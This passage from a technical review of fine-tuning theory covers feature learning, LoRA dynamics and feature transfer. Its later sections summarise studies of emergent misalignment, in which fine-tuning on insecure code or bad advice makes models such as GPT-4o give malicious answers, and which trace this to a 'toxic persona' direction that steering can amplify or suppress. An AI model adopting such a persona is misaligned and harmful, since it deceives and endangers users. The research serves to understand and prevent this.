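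The same paper proves that ordinary fine-tuning, with true labels and inputs from all d dimensions, can destroy related features. Suppose another task's direction has an overlap of 0.3 with the target direction. The neurons for that task then start closer to the target than the target's own neurons, whose typical overlap is 1/√128, or about 0.09. For p = 4, the search time is proportional to 1/m², so at equal rates the other task's neurons would finish the search about 12 times sooner. They turn towards the target and lose their original feature.

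In one simulation, the target task and another task had an overlap of 0.3. After 20 million steps of ordinary fine-tuning, the other task's neurons had reached an overlap of about 0.8 with the target direction, while the target's own neurons had not yet converged. With weak labels and inputs mostly from the target subspace, suitable target neurons reached an overlap of about 0.95 within 10,000 steps, and the other task's neurons barely moved. The weak network was a noisy copy of the true solution, not a trained network.

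A large overlap therefore speeds up learning, but it can also make the network forget an existing feature. The proof covers only one algorithm, and a penalty on weight changes could probably prevent the forgetting.

### When a small change is easy to learn

Fine-tuning can avoid the search for a new direction even if the pretrained weights don't contain it. *Gradient dynamics for low-rank fine-tuning beyond kernels* (Dayi and Chen, 2024) proves this for a simplified form of *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA). LoRA freezes a pretrained weight matrix and adds a trainable low-rank matrix, called an adapter, to it.

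Their base network has N neurons with weight vectors w_i of length 1. The labels come from a network in which every weight vector has moved along the same new direction u:

new w_i = w_i + ξ·c_i·u

Each c_i is randomly either 1/√N or -1/√N, and ξ sets the size of the change. One-pass SGD has to find u, which is orthogonal to all the pretrained weights. The student is given ξ and uses its own random signs in place of the c_i.

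In a single-index model with overlap m, a degree-p polynomial contributes only m^p to the loss. Here, both networks contain the same w_i, so their neurons are already strongly correlated. For ξ = 1 and N = 10, the correlation between corresponding neurons is (1 ± 0.1m)/1.1, with a plus if the student has the right sign. Its third power is approximately

0.75·(1 ± 0.3m)

This contains a term linear in m, so the drift is nonzero at m = 0. The random signs only partly cancel across neurons, which leaves a drift towards u or −u.

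As a result, the number of samples needed grows only linearly with d, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the activation's information exponent. For ξ = 1, it also grows as N³, provided no two pretrained weight vectors are nearly parallel. For larger changes, with ξ proportional to √N, the general guarantee requires perpendicular weight vectors and a number of samples that grows as N⁴.

Dayi and Chen also construct a case in which fine-tuning is provably easier than learning from scratch with correlational queries. The activation is a Hermite polynomial of degree p > 2, and the change to the weights makes all the weight vectors perpendicular to one another. Fine-tuning takes about d·N² samples. A correlational method starting from scratch needs either about d^(p/2) queries or a precision that corresponds to about d^(p/2) samples. For d = 1,000, N = 10 and p = 6, that is 100,000 samples for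 fine-tuning and a billion from scratch, ignoring constants.

For p = 3, the bound for training from scratch is only 32,000, so the advantage appears only at larger d. Methods that transform the labels could also learn from scratch with fewer samples, because the lower bound doesn't apply to them.

The simulations relax several assumptions of the proof. With ReLU, sigmoid, quadratic and cubic Hermite activations, the overlap grew without an initial plateau. Training the signs together with u was about twice as efficient as keeping them fixed. But as ξ increased, a plateau appeared and lengthened. Dayi and Chen expect a plateau once ξ reaches about d^(1/4)·√N, which is about 25 for their 1,000 inputs and 20 neurons. At that size, the change dominates the pretrained weights, and the problem again resembles learning from scratch.

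### Using one task's spike for another

Some applications use pretrained features without further training. *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for a two-layer classifier after one gradient step. For each pair of training classes, the step adds a spike along the average product of label and input. With two equally common classes, this spike points along the difference between the class means.

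Whether examples from classes the network has never seen form separate clusters in its features depends on where each class lies along the spike direction. If two new classes lie far out on opposite sides, they form tight, well-separated clusters. If both lie far out on the same side, each cluster is still tight, but the two are hard to tell apart. If two inputs are at right angles to the spike, the spike does not help distinguish them, which leaves only the random starting features.

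For example, a network trained to tell cats from trucks might separate dogs from buses but confuse two breeds of dog. In experiments on photographs of cars, birds and products, Yoo and colleagues found that new classes usually clustered better if they came from the same domain as the training classes. Adding related classes to the training data improved the clusters, but adding dissimilar ones did not. The theory covers only one step, so it doesn't show which spikes remain after long training.

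### Emergent misalignment and directions in activations

A small amount of fine-tuning can change a language model's behavior broadly. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model then also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. One explanation is that fine-tuning amplifies a direction the model already had.

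Such a direction can lie in the model's weights or in its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Steering means adding a direction to the activations, or removing one from them, without changing any weights.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 questions with bad answers, in areas such as health, law and car maintenance. They compared activations before and after fine-tuning, using a *sparse autoencoder* to break them down into 2.1 million candidate features. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly is active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters. Adding this "toxic persona" direction to the original GPT-4o's activations made it misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

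The feature was already more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Another 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples per step, removed almost all the misalignment caused by insecure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining creates many personas and that fine-tuning amplifies a harmful one because that persona makes the bad answers more likely.

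In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four openly available models. They searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that the features come from pretraining.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, moved a direction from one version of Qwen2.5-32B into another that shared only its pretraining. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on bad medical, financial and sports advice. The same three attention heads (parts of the model that move information between words) were among the five most relevant in all three versions. Restoring each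 version's five heads to their original behaviour reduced misalignment.

| Source | Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Vetter and colleagues | Add one feature to an aligned model | up to 62% |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Add a transplanted direction | 2.8%, against 1.1% for a random direction |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Remove the model's own direction | from 21% to 10% |
| Haseeb and Tahir | Restore five heads, medical | from 39% to 23% |
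| Haseeb and Tahir | Restore five heads, financial | from 51% to 13% |
| Haseeb and Tahir | Restore five heads, sports | from 42% to 11% |

The studies used different questions and graders, so their percentages aren't comparable. Haseeb and Tahir tested the heads on only nine questions. They also derived all three directions from answers written by the medical version, which may make the versions look more alike than they are.

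Removing a direction doesn't always reduce misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt steered Qwen2.5-32B away from the persona during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 19% to 28%, and in a smaller model it rose from 24% to 50%. The model can evidently learn the same behaviour another way.

### Rank-one adapters and directions in weights

A rank-one adapter changes a weight matrix using only two vectors, a and b. For an input x, it adds (a·x)·b to the layer's output. Training can change the direction of b in the weights, and this is also the direction along which the adapter shifts the layer's activations.

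Turner and colleagues (2025) showed that a single rank-one adapter can produce emergent misalignment, and reported a sharp transition during training. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-14B and risky financial advice. They compared the adapter's movement over five training steps with its movement over the next five, and found that its path turned abruptly around step 200. They found no matching change in misalignment, and the turn did not recur in later rounds of training. However, the misalignment scores they cite for this comparison come from a larger, rank-32 adapter, which weakens the evidence against a link between the turn and misalignment.

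Rao and colleagues also found that 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove the misalignment and prevent further training on risky advice from bringing it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the lengths matched, training on risky advice made the model misaligned again.

Other experiments suggest that low rank itself matters. On the same insecure code, Drake and Eberstadt measured 3.4% misaligned answers with a rank-32 adapter and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. They describe the persona as a shortcut that lowers the loss but becomes unnecessary when training can change more of the model. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that higher-rank adapters always learned the coding task better, but misalignment peaked at an intermediate rank.

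A fixed activation direction doesn't fully capture what an adapter does. The forum post *emergent misalignment on a budget* reports that training an adapter on one layer of a 32-billion-parameter model was enough to cause misalignment, but fixed vectors extracted from such adapters only partly reproduced it.

The match was closer on other tasks. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained adapters on tasks such as always choosing the risky option. In Gemma 3 12B, a single-layer adapter added nearly the same vector at almost every word, differing mainly in sign and length. Training such a vector directly worked about as well. But when the task was to identify a hidden function, different random seeds produced vectors with low cosine similarity, so there was no unique direction to find.

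### How far the theory applies to language models

These experiments resemble the theory of pretrained starts, because a small amount of fine-tuning seems to strengthen something that pretraining created. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) similarly reports that trained steering vectors improved performance in mathematics nearly as much as full fine-tuning in most cases, and argues that such vectors can only amplify existing features.

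The resemblance is only suggestive so far. The language-model studies measure how often a model misbehaves and which directions affect this, but they don't connect their results to the sample-complexity theorems or test how the number of examples needed depends on the starting overlap.

*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026) offers a gradient-based explanation of emergent misalignment. If two features have overlapping directions, strengthening one also strengthens the other. In several language models, features linked to the harmful training data were closer to features for harmful behaviour than features linked to harmless data were. Removing the training examples closest to toxic features reduced misalignment by 34.5%. These results support a role for overlap in determining which behaviours spread, but they don't show how many examples fine-tuning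 needs.

The theory also gives no simple reason to expect a sudden turn like the one at step 200, since it predicts steady progress without a long plateau when the starting overlap is large or the change is small and low-rank. A more direct test would be to weaken the persona direction in a pretrained model by several amounts and count how many bad examples it takes to misalign each version.
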